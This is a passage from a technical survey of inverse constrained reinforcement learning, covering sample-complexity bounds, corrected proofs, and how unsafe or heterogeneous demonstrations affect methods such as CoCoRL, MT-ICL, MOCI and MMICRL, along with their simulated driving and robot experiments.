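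A learner might instead track how often new demonstrations fall outside its hull. If demonstrations are spread evenly over the safe set, the probability that a new one falls outside equals the share of the set's volume that the hull has missed. *Economic cap coverings for log-concave measures* (Pafis, 2026) explains that Bárány and Larman proved the expected missing volume is of the same order as the volume of the "wet part". A point is in the wet part if a flat cut can remove it along with at most $1/k$ of the set's volume. For a set with flat sides, the wet part's volume is of order $(\log k)^{d-1}/k$, which eventually falls much faster than the average regret.

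Sets with flat sides are therefore the easiest to cover by volume but the hardest in terms of regret, because the best policies lie in their corners, which contain very little volume. Nearly every new demonstration may lie inside a learner's hull while the learner still earns much less than it safely could.

Suppose each of the four limits is 1 and the reward is the sum of the four features, so the best safe return is 4. If the demonstrations are scattered evenly over the box, each has a probability of $\varepsilon^4/24$ of coming within $\varepsilon$ of this return, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. After 118 tasks, the best demonstration typically falls short by 0.61, or 15%. Reducing the typical shortfall to 5% takes about 10,400 tasks, but 36 are enough if all the demonstrators share this reward and choose with rationality $\beta = 5$. Greater rationality thus lowers the number of tasks needed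 in this example, contrary to Theorem 4.

Pafis extends the covering results behind Bárány and Larman's theorem to log-concave distributions, whose densities have concave logarithms. Demonstrations from Boltzmann demonstrators who share one linear reward follow such a distribution if policies would be spread evenly over the feature space without the reward's effect. A mixture of demonstrations for different rewards usually does not, so the extension usually doesn't apply to the multi-task case.

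### Recovering the exact cost function

In Lemma 3.2, Kim and colleagues give a condition for demonstrations to determine the true cost function $c^*$ up to scale. They treat $c^*$ as a vector with one entry for each state-action pair and require $|S||A|$ distinct optimal experts, or 500 for 100 states and five actions. If the constraint binds for every expert, all the experts have the same true cost, so $c^*$ is orthogonal to the difference between any two of their occupancy measures. The lemma states that $c^*$ is the only such vector up to scale.

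All occupancy measures have the same total, which is $H$ in an episode of $H$ steps, for example. The entries of the difference between any two of them therefore sum to zero, so the vector of all ones is orthogonal to every difference, just as $c^*$ is. Unless $c^*$ is itself constant, at least two independent vectors satisfy this orthogonality condition, however many experts there are.

The repair is easy in the paper's finite-horizon setting, where the cost limit is zero. An expert at the limit has a total cost of zero, so $c^*$ is orthogonal to the expert's occupancy measure, while the vector of all ones is not. If 499 experts at the limit have linearly independent occupancy measures, they determine $c^*$ up to scale. The lemma requires only that no expert be a mixture of the others, which is too weak. For example, no corner of a square is a mixture of the other three, but any three corners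 determine the plane that contains the fourth.

With discounting, the experts can determine the safe set but not the cost function. Occupancy measures must then satisfy the flow equation from the previous section at each state, so they fill a space of $|S||A| - |S| = |S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, or 400 in the example. The constraint's boundary is a flat surface within that space, and 400 experts on the boundary determine it if they are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies on the smallest flat surface containing the others. The known rewards then show which side is forbidden, because the experts would have earned more reward by crossing the boundary.

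The cost function itself remains ambiguous. For any function $h$ of the state, define

$$c'(s,a) = c^*(s,a) + h(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')$$

The flow equations imply that replacing $c^*$ with $c'$ changes every policy's cost by the same amount, $\sum_s \mu_0(s)h(s)$. If the threshold changes by that amount too, the same policies remain safe, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish the two cost functions. The ambiguity matters only if the dynamics change, because different policies may then be safe under $c'$ and $c^*$.

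The lemma also requires each expert to be optimal and to lie strictly inside the set of possible occupancy measures, which conflicts with the lemma's purpose. At such a point, only the safety constraint stops the expert from earning more. The expert could move in any direction along the constraint's boundary, and because the expert is optimal, none of these moves can improve the return. This is possible only if the reward is a multiple of the cost, apart from terms like those in $h$ that affect all policies equally. All 500 experts would then be pursuing effectively the same task and would differ only in how they broke ties.

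In the driving square, for example, a driver at (0.2, 0.1) is optimal only if they don't care about tailgating. Drivers who do care go to the corners at (0.2, 0) or (0.2, 0.2), and those two corners are enough to determine the speeding limit. We can therefore drop the requirement that experts lie strictly inside the set and require only that the constraint binds and that the experts are affinely independent. If there are several constraints, each needs enough experts, but an expert at a corner where two constraints bind counts towards both.

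### Keeping the average violation low

The learner needs fewer assumptions about the experts if it only has to be safe on average over tasks. Lemma 3.3 of Kim and colleagues concerns how many tasks the learner must see to estimate the average difference between its cost and the demonstrator's for every candidate cost function at once.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $K$ independent numbers is likely to be from its expected value. If the numbers lie in an interval of length $B$, the average is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2/B^2}$. Adding up this probability over all $|\mathcal{C}|$ candidates and requiring the total to be at most $\delta$ gives

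$$K \ge \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}$$

In Kim and colleagues' theory, costs can range from −1 to 1. Over an episode of $H$ steps, a policy's total cost then lies between $-H$ and $H$, and the difference between two policies' costs lies between $-2H$ and $2H$. The length of this interval, $B$, is therefore $4H$, but they use $2H$. With a million candidates, a failure probability of 5% and an allowed error of 0.05 per step, the correction raises the number of tasks needed from about 14,000 to about 56,000. The lower figure is right when costs lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the neural network that Kim and colleagues use in practice.

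Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of tasks. Adding candidates increases it much less. With costs between 0 and 1, going from a million candidates to a billion adds only about 5,500 tasks. But Theorem 3.5 allows an excess cost of three times the estimation error, so keeping that part of the excess to 0.05 per step takes nine times as many tasks, or about 126,000.

The learner needs far fewer tasks to avoid constraints that are too strict. Kim and colleagues want any candidate that permits all the training demonstrators to permit most new ones too. With the same million candidates and 5% figures, their use of Hoeffding's inequality implies about 3,500 tasks, but a direct argument gives 328. A candidate that forbids more than 5% of demonstrators permits all $K$ training demonstrators with probability below $0.95^K$, so with 328 tasks the probability that any such candidate among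 the million permits them all is below 5%.

These counts don't depend on the number of states, and they hold even if the demonstrators are suboptimal or the tasks are not varied. But if the training tasks are all alike, the guarantee covers only similar tasks.

### Choosing the tasks

All the counts so far assume that the learner cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues show how much a learner can gain by choosing them, though their results are for a shared reward rather than a shared constraint.

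If the learner can design both the environment and the task rewards, it needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations to find the shared reward of every state to within $\varepsilon$. In one construction, the demonstrator can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with zero reward. The learner adds a known task reward to each state, and the demonstrator's choice shows whether the sum of the shared and task rewards is positive. Each demonstration halves the remaining range for every state at once. If the unknown values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

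If an adversary chooses the tasks, the learner may make up to order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown values and a mistake is a policy that falls short of the best return by more than $\varepsilon$. For 100 states and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the exact bound in the proof is about 164,000 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make at least order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes on average, so the worst case grows with $d$. The number of tasks needed when the learner chooses them does not. Both bounds are on the number of mistakes, which can be much smaller than the number of tasks. For example, an adversary could repeat a familiar task a thousand times, and the learner would make no mistakes and learn nothing from the repetitions.

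In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the task rewards. Accuracy then depends on what Amin and colleagues call spread, a measure of how much the available policies differ in the direction where they differ least. For example, if all policies visit two states in a fixed ratio, the spread is zero and no choice of rewards can separate the values of those states.

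Choosing which tasks are demonstrated could help even more with constraints. A choice between staying and leaving only shows whether a value is above or below some number, but an optimal demonstrator who stops at a limit reveals its exact value. One hurried driver whose reward is known can reveal a speed limit that could not be identified from a thousand relaxed drivers who stay below it.

Robotics researchers already consider whether a constraint affects the best trajectory when they design demonstrations. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) describes a system that turns instructions in everyday language into robot control, using two equally large sets of demonstrations for each example task. Avoiding the unsafe region changes the best trajectory in only one of the sets. The active method of Qiu and colleagues chooses informative tasks automatically.

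### Why variety matters more than the count

Many demonstrations can contain little information if they are alike. All twenty routes that Shah and colleagues gave MOCI had the same start and goal. More routes by the same two kinds of traveller would mostly cross the same cells, so they would correct few of MOCI's bans on harmless cells. A single traveller with a different destination could correct more of these bans.

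Tran and colleagues model each person's behaviour as a mix of a few shared patterns, and give a precise condition for how much these mixes must vary. Suppose there are two patterns, and the learner has already inferred each commuter's mix from other stations. To work out both patterns at a new station, it needs data there from commuters with two different mixes, because each mix supplies one equation and there are two unknowns. More commuters with the same mix would only repeat the same equation. The people who visit each state must therefore have mixes that differ enough to determine all the patterns, but no single person has to visit every state.

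Tran and colleagues confirmed experimentally that this kind of coverage matters separately from the amount of data. At selected states, they deleted observations of the people who contributed most to one direction of variation, and at control states they deleted the same number without regard to direction. The error in the targeted direction grew as they deleted more, and the extra error relative to the controls was concentrated in that direction.

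Additional tasks can also stop helping early. *Generalize and Guide* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robot tasks from a few demonstrations, found that going from two to four background tasks improved block stacking but made almost no difference to lever pulling. The paper suggests that performance levels off once the tasks are diverse enough. Like the work on commuters, this result concerns rewards, so it only suggests what might happen with constraints.

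For inferring constraints, variety in which limits bind matters more than variety in rewards. Two demonstrators with very different rewards can provide the same information. In the four-feature box, drivers with reward weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (9, 2, 5, 1) both go to the corner where all four limits bind. Only the signs of the weights determine a driver's corner, so a thousand drivers with all-positive weights show the learner just one corner.

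Suppose that 99% of drivers avoid all four risky behaviours and that the remaining 1% are spread evenly over the other 15 corners. After 1,000 tasks, CoCoRL will still be missing about 7.7 of them on average. This hardly matters for another driver from the same population, who needs a missing corner only about 0.5% of the time. But if the learner's next task is equally likely to need any of the 16 corners, it will need a missing one 48% of the time. Sixteen demonstrations, chosen so that there is one at each corner, would reduce the regret to zero for every linear reward.

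## What happens if demonstrations are noisy, unsafe or follow different rules?

The guarantees so far assume that the learner knows every demonstrator's feature expectations exactly, that all the demonstrators are safe, and that the same rules apply to all of them. Recordings of real drivers may satisfy none of these assumptions. Recording more trips by the same drivers reduces estimation errors, but it doesn't correct for unsafe driving or reveal hazards that nobody measured.

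### Estimating from a limited number of trips

Suppose a driver's speeding averages exactly 0.2, the limit, but the recorded trips happen to average 0.25. CoCoRL then takes 0.25 as the driver's average and permits policies whose true average is 0.25.

Theorem 5 of Lindner and colleagues limits this error. With $k$ demonstrators, $n$ constraints and $d$ features, it asks each demonstrator for more than

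$$n_{\text{traj}} = \frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy in the estimated hull then exceeds any threshold by more than $\epsilon$. A permitted policy's cost is a weighted average of the demonstrators' estimated costs, so it can exceed a threshold by more than $\epsilon$ only if at least one estimate is more than $\epsilon$ too high. There are $nk$ estimates, and the proof allows each one a failure probability of $\delta/(nk)$.

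The proof makes a mistake when it applies McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent inputs is likely to stray from its mean. If each trajectory's total cost lies in an interval of length $B$, changing one trajectory changes the average by at most $B/n_{\text{traj}}$. The inequality uses the sum of the squares of these changes, which is $B^2/n_{\text{traj}}$:

$$\Pr[\text{estimate too high by at least } \epsilon] \le \exp\left(-\frac{2\epsilon^2 n_{\text{traj}}}{B^2}\right)$$

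The published proof has $B$ in place of $B^2$. It also sets $B = d/(1-\gamma)$, which is larger than necessary. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so a discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. With both corrections, the requirement becomes

$$n_{\text{traj}} \ge \frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With four features, four constraints, 200 demonstrators, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the published formula gives about 19,400 trips per demonstrator and the corrected one about 48,400. The published number is high enough only with at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ features, which is ten here.

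The difference can matter. Suppose each of the 200 drivers incurs a cost of 1 at every step on half of all trips and no cost on the rest. A trip's total is then 10 or 0, and the average is 5, exactly the threshold. After 19,400 trips each, the probability that at least one driver's estimate is too high by 0.1 or more is about 40%, not 5%. After 48,400 trips each, it is about 0.1%. A new reward that favours the costly behaviour would lead the learner to the highest estimate.

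The large number of trips comes mostly from allowing for totals anywhere between 0 and 10. Only 484 trips per driver would be needed if no trip could total more than 1. The learner also has to guess the number of constraints, $n$, but this matters little. Assuming 40 constraints instead of four raises the number of trips per driver from 48,400 to about 59,900.

### A hull that allows for every error

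Theorem 5 tolerates an excess of $\epsilon$. For exact safety with high probability, Lindner and colleagues suggest the guaranteed hull. The learner draws a confidence set $C_i$ around each demonstrator's estimate, large enough that it probably contains the true point. It then permits only the points that lie in the hull wherever the true points are within these sets:

$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \bigcap_{x_1 \in C_1,\dots,x_k \in C_k} \text{conv}(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

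Return to the three drivers at (0,0), (0.2,0) and (0,0.2), and suppose that each estimate could be off by up to $e$ in either feature. Every side of the triangle then moves inwards:

$$x \ge e, \qquad y \ge e, \qquad x + y \le 0.2 - 2e$$

With an error $e$ of 0.02, the highest permitted sum of speeding and tailgating falls from 0.2 to 0.16. At 0.05, the guaranteed hull contains only the point (0.05, 0.05), and with any larger error it is empty. If trip totals can range from 0 to 10, the standard bounds require about 110,000 trips per driver to reduce the error to 0.05 with 95% confidence.

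If the hull has no interior, the guaranteed hull is empty however small the errors are, as long as every feature has some error. The guaranteed hull is therefore empty whenever there are fewer than $d+1$ demonstrators. It is also empty if no recorded driver ever collides, because the data can't prove that any driver's true collision rate is exactly zero. In that case, an engineer could forbid collisions separately and build the hull from the other features.

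The guaranteed hull also takes more computation, because the learner must intersect many hulls built from different corners of the confidence sets. Lindner and colleagues still consider it a promising alternative to treating the estimates as exact.

### One trip per person

Lindner and colleagues note that the learner needs a further assumption when it has only one trajectory from each demonstrator, as when a roadside camera records thousands of drivers once each. It could assume, for example, that the environment is deterministic or that each individual trajectory is safe.

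A deterministic environment is not enough to keep the learner within the rules if demonstrators act randomly. In the coin-toss example, the environment involves no chance, but one recorded toss places a demonstrator at (1,0) or (0,1). After a few demonstrators, the hull probably contains both points, so the learner may always take the same action, twice as often as the rules allow. This problem doesn't arise if every trajectory is safe by itself.

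The learner could also average over people, although this is not in the paper. If every driver in a group is safe, the average of their feature expectations is also safe, and one trip from each driver is enough to estimate it. The learner can build a hull from the averages of several groups. It must group drivers by something fixed before the trip, such as the type of vehicle. If it grouped trips by speed, the fast group's average could exceed the limit even though every driver was safe. The hull of averages is smaller than the hull of individuals, and each group needs as many drivers as the number of trips otherwise needed from a single driver.

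### One unsafe driver

CoCoRL allows for unskilled demonstrators but not unsafe ones. Suppose speeding and tailgating each have a limit of 0.2, four drivers are at the corners of the safe square, and a fifth is at (0.6, 0). The fifth driver's speeding is three times the limit, but the hull now extends to that point.

| Reward per unit of speeding, tailgating | Best permitted point | Within the real limits? |
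|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (0.6, 0) | no |
| 1, 1 | (0.6, 0) | no |
| 1, 3 | (0.2, 0.2) | yes |
| −1, 1 | (0, 0.2) | yes |

The learner picks the best point in the hull. With a linear reward, that point is a corner, and the unsafe driver has added a new corner. If all reward directions are equally likely, the learner breaks the speed limit on 43% of new tasks. Adding thousands of safe drivers would not change this figure, because their points all lie inside the square.

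More data therefore increases the risk. If 1% of drivers are unsafe, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Building the hull greedily doesn't help either, because the learner starts from (0,0) and adds the farthest point first, which is the unsafe driver's.

The damage does have a limit. If no demonstrator exceeds a threshold by more than some amount, no policy in the hull does either, so drivers who are slightly over the limit do little harm. More precisely, a single unsafe driver adds at most that driver's excess times the weight $\lambda_i$ the learner gives them. This suggests capping the weights, although Lindner and colleagues don't test it. With 20 safe drivers at each corner of the square, one unsafe driver at (0.6, 0) and no weight above 0.1, the most the learner can speed is

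$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.24$$

This is much closer to the limit of 0.2, and all four corners remain available. But a cap would also exclude a safe corner that only one driver had demonstrated. When the rewards are unknown, the learner can't distinguish a lone driver who violated the constraint from one who was the only driver with a reason to speed.

### Experts who are safe only on average

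MT-ICL seems more tolerant. Kim and colleagues assume only that the demonstrators' true cost, averaged over tasks, is at most zero. The demonstrators don't have to be optimal. The single-task guarantee compares the learner with its demonstrator, so if the demonstrator is unsafe, the learner is at most slightly more unsafe.

The multi-task algorithm is stricter than its assumption because it keeps only the candidate cost functions under which every observed demonstrator is safe. Suppose nine demonstrators have a true cost of −1 and the tenth has a true cost of 5. Their average cost of −0.4 satisfies the assumption, but the algorithm eliminates the true cost function because the tenth demonstrator is unsafe under it.

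If costs can't be negative, the assumption rules out unsafe demonstrators, because the costs can average zero only if every cost is zero. Without a condition like this on the costs, the proof of Theorem 3.5 has the gap described earlier. The theorem therefore offers little protection against unsafe demonstrators.

If one reckless demonstrator cuts through B2, the only forbidden cell in the ten-cell grid, every remaining candidate constraint must give B2 a cost of zero. The constraint player then cannot penalize the learners for entering B2, so they cut through it too.

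The regression that Kim and colleagues use in practice tolerates more rule-breaking by demonstrators. If all the learners cross B2 in the first round and a fraction $v$ of the demonstrators do too, the cell's value is $(1-v)/(1+v)$. This is at least the cut-off of 0.5 if at most a third of the demonstrators break the rule. The regression can forbid a cell that a demonstrator visited, which is a drawback when every demonstrator is safe but helps here.

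Suboptimal demonstrators cause a different error. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers a limit on expected cost when the reward is known. According to the paper, if the demonstrations were suboptimal, the method would probably learn some other constraint that makes them look optimal. For example, if a driver stays at 20 out of habit where the limit is 30, the method might infer a limit of 20. Such a mistake lowers the learner's reward but doesn't make the learner unsafe.

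### Contradictions, rankings and trusted recordings

One unsafe step can lead to the wrong conclusion when a method looks for constraints consistent with all the data. This applies to the method of Chou and colleagues and to the one in *DEMONSTRATE*, which sets the same conditions.

On the ten-cell grid, the courier's detour proves that B2 or B3 is forbidden. If a careless walker then goes from B1 through B2 to A2, the learner concludes that B2 is safe and B3 is forbidden, but both conclusions are wrong. If the cleaner has also walked through B3, no constraint fits all the demonstrations. This is safer than a wrong conclusion, because an engineer can tell from the contradiction that some demonstration is unsafe or suboptimal.

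The learner can use unsafe recordings if someone identifies them. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) that learns from rankings. Suppose a fast trip earns a reward of 8 and a slow one earns 5, but people rank the slow trip higher. The method then looks for a penalty on the fast trip that outweighs the difference of 3. Liu and colleagues also describe ICSDICE, which uses a mixed set of recordings in which those from safe experts are labelled. When some behaviour earns more than the experts did, ICSDICE searches for the forbidden action among those the experts never took.

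Both methods need known rewards as well as rankings or trusted recordings. Newer work mostly avoids the problem. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) still assume their demonstrations are safe.

### A hazard that nobody recorded

Lindner and colleagues name two main limitations of CoCoRL. It needs safe demonstrations, and outside small finite problems it needs suitable features. We can calculate what an unsuitable set of features costs. Write the true cost as $c(s,a) = \phi^\top \mathbf{f}(s,a) + h(s,a)$, where $h$ is the part that the features miss, and let $H(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of $h$. For a policy $\pi$ in the hull with weights $\lambda_i$,

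$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i J(\pi_i^*) + \Big[H(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i H(\pi_i^*)\Big]$$

The sum outside the brackets is at most the threshold, so the learner can exceed the threshold only by causing more of the missing hazard than the demonstrators did.

In the earlier example, no feature recorded driving on the pavement, so $h$ is the whole cost and the hull doesn't limit it. More demonstrations would not help, because they enlarge the hull without adding the missing feature.

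A small error does less harm. If the features miss at most $\eta$ of the cost at each step, the excess is at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.2, as large as the entire speeding limit in the driving example. After training the policy in simulation, an engineer can also measure other quantities, such as time spent on the pavement, and compare them with the demonstrators' values, but this catches only hazards that someone has thought of.

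MT-ICL has the same weakness if the true cost function is not among the candidates. The single-task proof requires that the true cost score no higher than the best candidate. If the closest candidate differs from the true cost by up to $\eta$ at each step, the bound on the excess cost grows by $2\eta H$, where $H$ is now the number of steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an $\eta$ of 0.01 adds 20 to the bound.

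A larger set of candidate costs is more likely to contain the true one, but it also gives the constraint player more ways to forbid harmless behaviour. In their single-task experiments, Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit with a constraint that depended only on speed, which requires knowing in advance that the rule concerns speed.

### A rule for everyone or a group's habit?

Suppose trucks tailgate by 0.1 and cars by 0.2. There may be one limit of 0.2 for everybody, with truck drivers preferring to keep more distance, or trucks may have a stricter limit of 0.1. The recordings are the same in both cases, so a learner that doesn't know the rewards can't tell which is true.

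If the rules differ, pooling the demonstrations is unsafe. CoCoRL's hull would let a truck tailgate by 0.2, because the hull guarantees only that drivers meet the loosest limit in the group. Contradictory rules are worse. Suppose one feature records a car's position across the road, and half the demonstrators come from a country that drives on the left and half from one that drives on the right. The average position is the middle of the road, so the hull permits driving there. MT-ICL's theory could still forbid the middle, since nobody drove there, but it would have to permit both sides in both countries.

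MOCI, the method of Shah and colleagues, assumes that the rules are the same for everyone and attributes differences between routes to travellers' preferences. It repeatedly estimates how likely each route is to come from each group, then updates each group's preferences and the shared list of forbidden cells. Someone has to choose the number of groups in advance, and a wrong number can merge different kinds of traveller or split one kind in two.

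MOCI bans an unvisited cell if the ban makes the demonstrations more probable and the total improvement across groups exceeds a threshold. A single group can supply all of that improvement, so if rock lovers have good reason to cross a certain cell but never do, MOCI may ban it for grass lovers too. Shah and colleagues say that a ban must make the demonstrations more probable in all groups simultaneously, but this condition has no effect because banning a cell that nobody visited can't make the observed routes less probable in any group. A single visit by anyone prevents MOCI from banning a cell for any group, so one reckless traveller can make MOCI miss a real rule.

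On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. For a list of forbidden cells, 0.027 means fewer than one wrong cell per grid on average. But modelling separate groups explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on demonstrations from two kinds of traveller, the average error over 50 runs was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two. The standard deviation between runs was more than 0.03 in both cases.

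Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, make the opposite assumption. Their method, MMICRL, gives all demonstrators the same reward function and explains differences through constraints. It repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how often each type of demonstrator takes each action in each state, and assign every trajectory to the type it fits best. MMICRL compares whole trajectories because different types may behave alike at any given moment.
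2. Learn a separate constraint for each type.
3. Train a policy for each type under its own constraint, with a bonus for behaving like that type and unlike the others.

Qiao and colleagues tested MMICRL on four simulated robots. Each robot came in two types, one moving forwards and one backwards, with opposite restrictions on where it could go. The table compares MMICRL with a method that learns one constraint for both types. It gives the percentage of runs with a violation for each type:

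| Robot | One constraint for both types | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Ant | 0%, 67% | 0%, 0% |
| Swimmer | 79%, 100% | 55%, 28% |
| Walker | 100%, 100% | 31%, 25% |

Separate constraints clearly helped, though the swimmer and the walker still broke the rules often. In a preliminary test based on recordings from German motorways, one type of car had to keep a distance of at least 20 metres and the other at least 40. Under the learned policies, cars of the first type always kept more than 20 metres, and cars of the second type mostly kept more than 40.

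These tests don't show that MMICRL can distinguish a rule from a habit, because the types had different rules. If truck drivers kept their distance only out of habit, MMICRL would infer a stricter limit for trucks and make them needlessly cautious. But if trucks do have a stricter limit, MOCI's assumption is dangerous because it would apply the cars' rule to them.

CoCoRL could use MMICRL's groups to build a separate hull for each type, but it would be sensitive to sorting errors. Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of the trajectories wrong labels in the first round of training, and MMICRL recovered because it sorted them again in later rounds. A car driver still in the truck group after the last round would extend the trucks' hull to 0.2, just as an unsafe truck driver would.

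## What have the experiments shown?

Lindner et al. and Kim et al. tested their methods in simulations. The experiments mainly measure how much return CoCoRL loses by staying inside its hull, and whether MT-ICL finds a better constraint when it pools several tasks. They provide little evidence about unsafe demonstrators or conflicting rules, because a computer optimised every demonstrator under the same true constraints.

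### CoCoRL on grids

The simplest tests of CoCoRL use 10-by-10 grids. Twenty goal cells give an average reward of 1, and four constraints cap how often an agent may visit ten limited cells. Demonstrators on the same grid value the goals slightly differently. Lindner and colleagues ran every test with 100 random seeds, which determine random choices such as the cells' positions.

They compared CoCoRL with the three kinds of learned penalty and with an idealised form of imitation, which keeps the demonstrators' exact policies and picks the one that earns most under the new reward. They report the results as curves without numbers, so the table gives only their direction:

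| Test | CoCoRL | Idealised imitation | Learned penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goals, same dynamics | safe, return approaches the safe maximum | identical to CoCoRL | many violations |
| New goals | safe | identical to CoCoRL | unsafe |
| Random moves removed | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

CoCoRL's safety is expected here because the grids are small enough to solve exactly by linear programming, so Theorem 1 applies in full. The returns support Kim and colleagues' objection that CoCoRL only replays what experts did. It never beat the best demonstrator in the first two tests when it used the full occupancy measure as its features. The zero-regret theorem does not cover new goals, and more demonstrations may not help much with them because none of the demonstrators was trying to reach the cells that now bring a reward.

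In the third test, 20% of moves were random for the demonstrators and none were for the learner. Imitation became unsafe because moves that had failed up to 20% of the time now always succeeded, so a policy that had been exactly at a limit could exceed it. CoCoRL recalculated how often each policy would visit the limited cells and stayed within the limits.

However, this is the easier direction of change. On the grid without noise, an agent can choose to act at random a fifth of the time and so visit every cell as often as the demonstrators did. On a noisier grid, an agent can't cancel the noise, so the hull may contain no policy it can follow. Lindner and colleagues did not test a change to a noisier grid.

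The penalties failed in different ways in an additional analysis of the unchanged grid. Known Reward IRL earned a high return but stayed unsafe. Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL were unsafe at first and became safe with more demonstrations, but then earned less than they safely could. On smaller, three-by-three grids, Lindner and colleagues also tried maximum margin IRL, which finds the reward that makes the demonstrator's choices better than the alternatives by the widest margin. It earned slightly higher returns than maximum entropy IRL but was less safe.

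Another test removed the dynamics, so a policy was a single choice of feature values. CoCoRL needed more demonstrations as the number of features grew, but the number of constraints made no noticeable difference. In this test, at least, the formula for the number of corners overestimated the effect of extra constraints.

### CoCoRL at a road junction

The driving experiment better tests whether CoCoRL can do something new. A simulated car approaches a four-way junction, where it can speed up or slow down, and can turn left, turn right or go straight. Each demonstrator aims to go in one of these three directions and has a random preference about speed and heading.

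The true constraints allow speeding in 20% of time steps, following too closely in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and colliding in 5%. These limits suit a test of soft constraints, but a policy that counts as safe in this experiment could still drive dangerously and have accidents.

Lindner and colleagues again ran three tests, this time with five seeds. The first kept the tasks and the traffic the same. The second used only demonstrators who turned left or right, and rewarded the learner for going straight. The third used demonstrations among defensive drivers, who keep a long distance from other cars, and tested the learner among aggressive ones, who keep a short distance.

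CoCoRL stayed within the limits in all three tests and reached high returns with about 200 demonstrations. Idealised imitation got higher returns in the first test, where it had perfect copies of good policies and did not have to search for one. It got much lower returns than CoCoRL when the task was to go straight on, because nobody had demonstrated that. It also became unsafe among aggressive drivers. The penalty method usually avoided crashes, which lower the return anyway, but it often ignored the limits on speeding and following distance, which conflicted with the reward.

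Unlike on the grids, CoCoRL therefore succeeded at a task that no demonstrator had done, but its success depended on the choice of features. The simulator provides nine, and Lindner and colleagues gave CoCoRL only the four that the true constraints limit. One of the other five records whether the car reached its goal by going straight on, and including it would have ruled out the new task. Lindner and colleagues note that CoCoRL also works with all nine features but needs more, and more diverse, demonstrations.

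Lindner and colleagues plot how often the learner fell back on standing still before the junction, but give no percentage. The learner did this occasionally, when the hull was small and the optimiser found no permitted policy.

A low return could therefore mean that the hull contained no good policy or that the optimiser failed to find one. The figure of 200 demonstrations is ambiguous in the same way. The calculation for a box with four features gave 118 tasks for a 95% chance of zero regret, but it assumed optimal demonstrators and a perfect optimiser. The real search covered only driving controllers with five adjustable numbers.

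The fallback also lowers the measured violation rates, since a stationary car breaks no rules. Lindner and colleagues checked for this and found that every policy the optimiser found in the hull was truly safe. CoCoRL took about 5 hours per experiment, compared with 20 for the penalty method, because it optimises a policy only once, after inferring the constraints.

### MT-ICL's game on a single task

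Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task version of their game on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which earns reward for moving in one direction. In one experiment the ant had to keep its speed below 0.75, and in the other it had to stay on one side of a sloping line. The learner received 20 recorded trajectories and was told which measurements the rule depended on.

With three seeds for each rule, the learned constraints converged to the true ones. The learners eventually earned at least as much reward as the experts, and their violations approached the experts' level. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, the game no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learners earned more reward than the noisy experts and were about as safe. This fits Theorem 3.1, which also covers suboptimal demonstrators.

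They also compared the game with an adapted version of the method that Chou and colleagues proposed in 2018. The table gives the error in the learned constraint and the learner's reward and true cost per episode, relative to the expert's:

| Rule | Method | Constraint error | Extra reward | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Game, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
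| Position | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Game, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds, the game had the smallest error for both rules. On the position task, its learner earned more reward than the expert and incurred less cost. On the speed task, it earned 47 more reward than the expert but also incurred 22 more cost. Theorem 3.1 allows a small excess in cost like this while the constraint player still has some regret.

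Kim and colleagues' adaptation removed much of what distinguishes the older method. They considered the older method's hit-and-run sampling infeasible for episodes of more than 1,000 steps in 30 dimensions, so they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, starting from an imitation of the expert. They then kept the trajectories that earned more reward than the expert. They also replaced the integer programme with the regression from their own method.

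The main remaining difference is that the adapted method fits the constraint once, while the game repeatedly generates new behaviour and refits the constraint. The table is therefore good evidence that repeating the process helps. For the speed rule, the adapted method's error was almost the same as the game's error after one round. But the table does not show how the original method would compare on the problems it was designed for, which have known dynamics, hard constraints and optimal demonstrations of several tasks.

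### Recovering a maze from ten goals

The multi-task experiment uses a maze whose walls the ant can walk through at a cost of 1 per time step. The ten tasks have goals in the ten cells of the rightmost column, and each has two possible starting points on the left. The learner knows the goals and sees expert demonstrations for all ten tasks, but it never interacts with the real walls.

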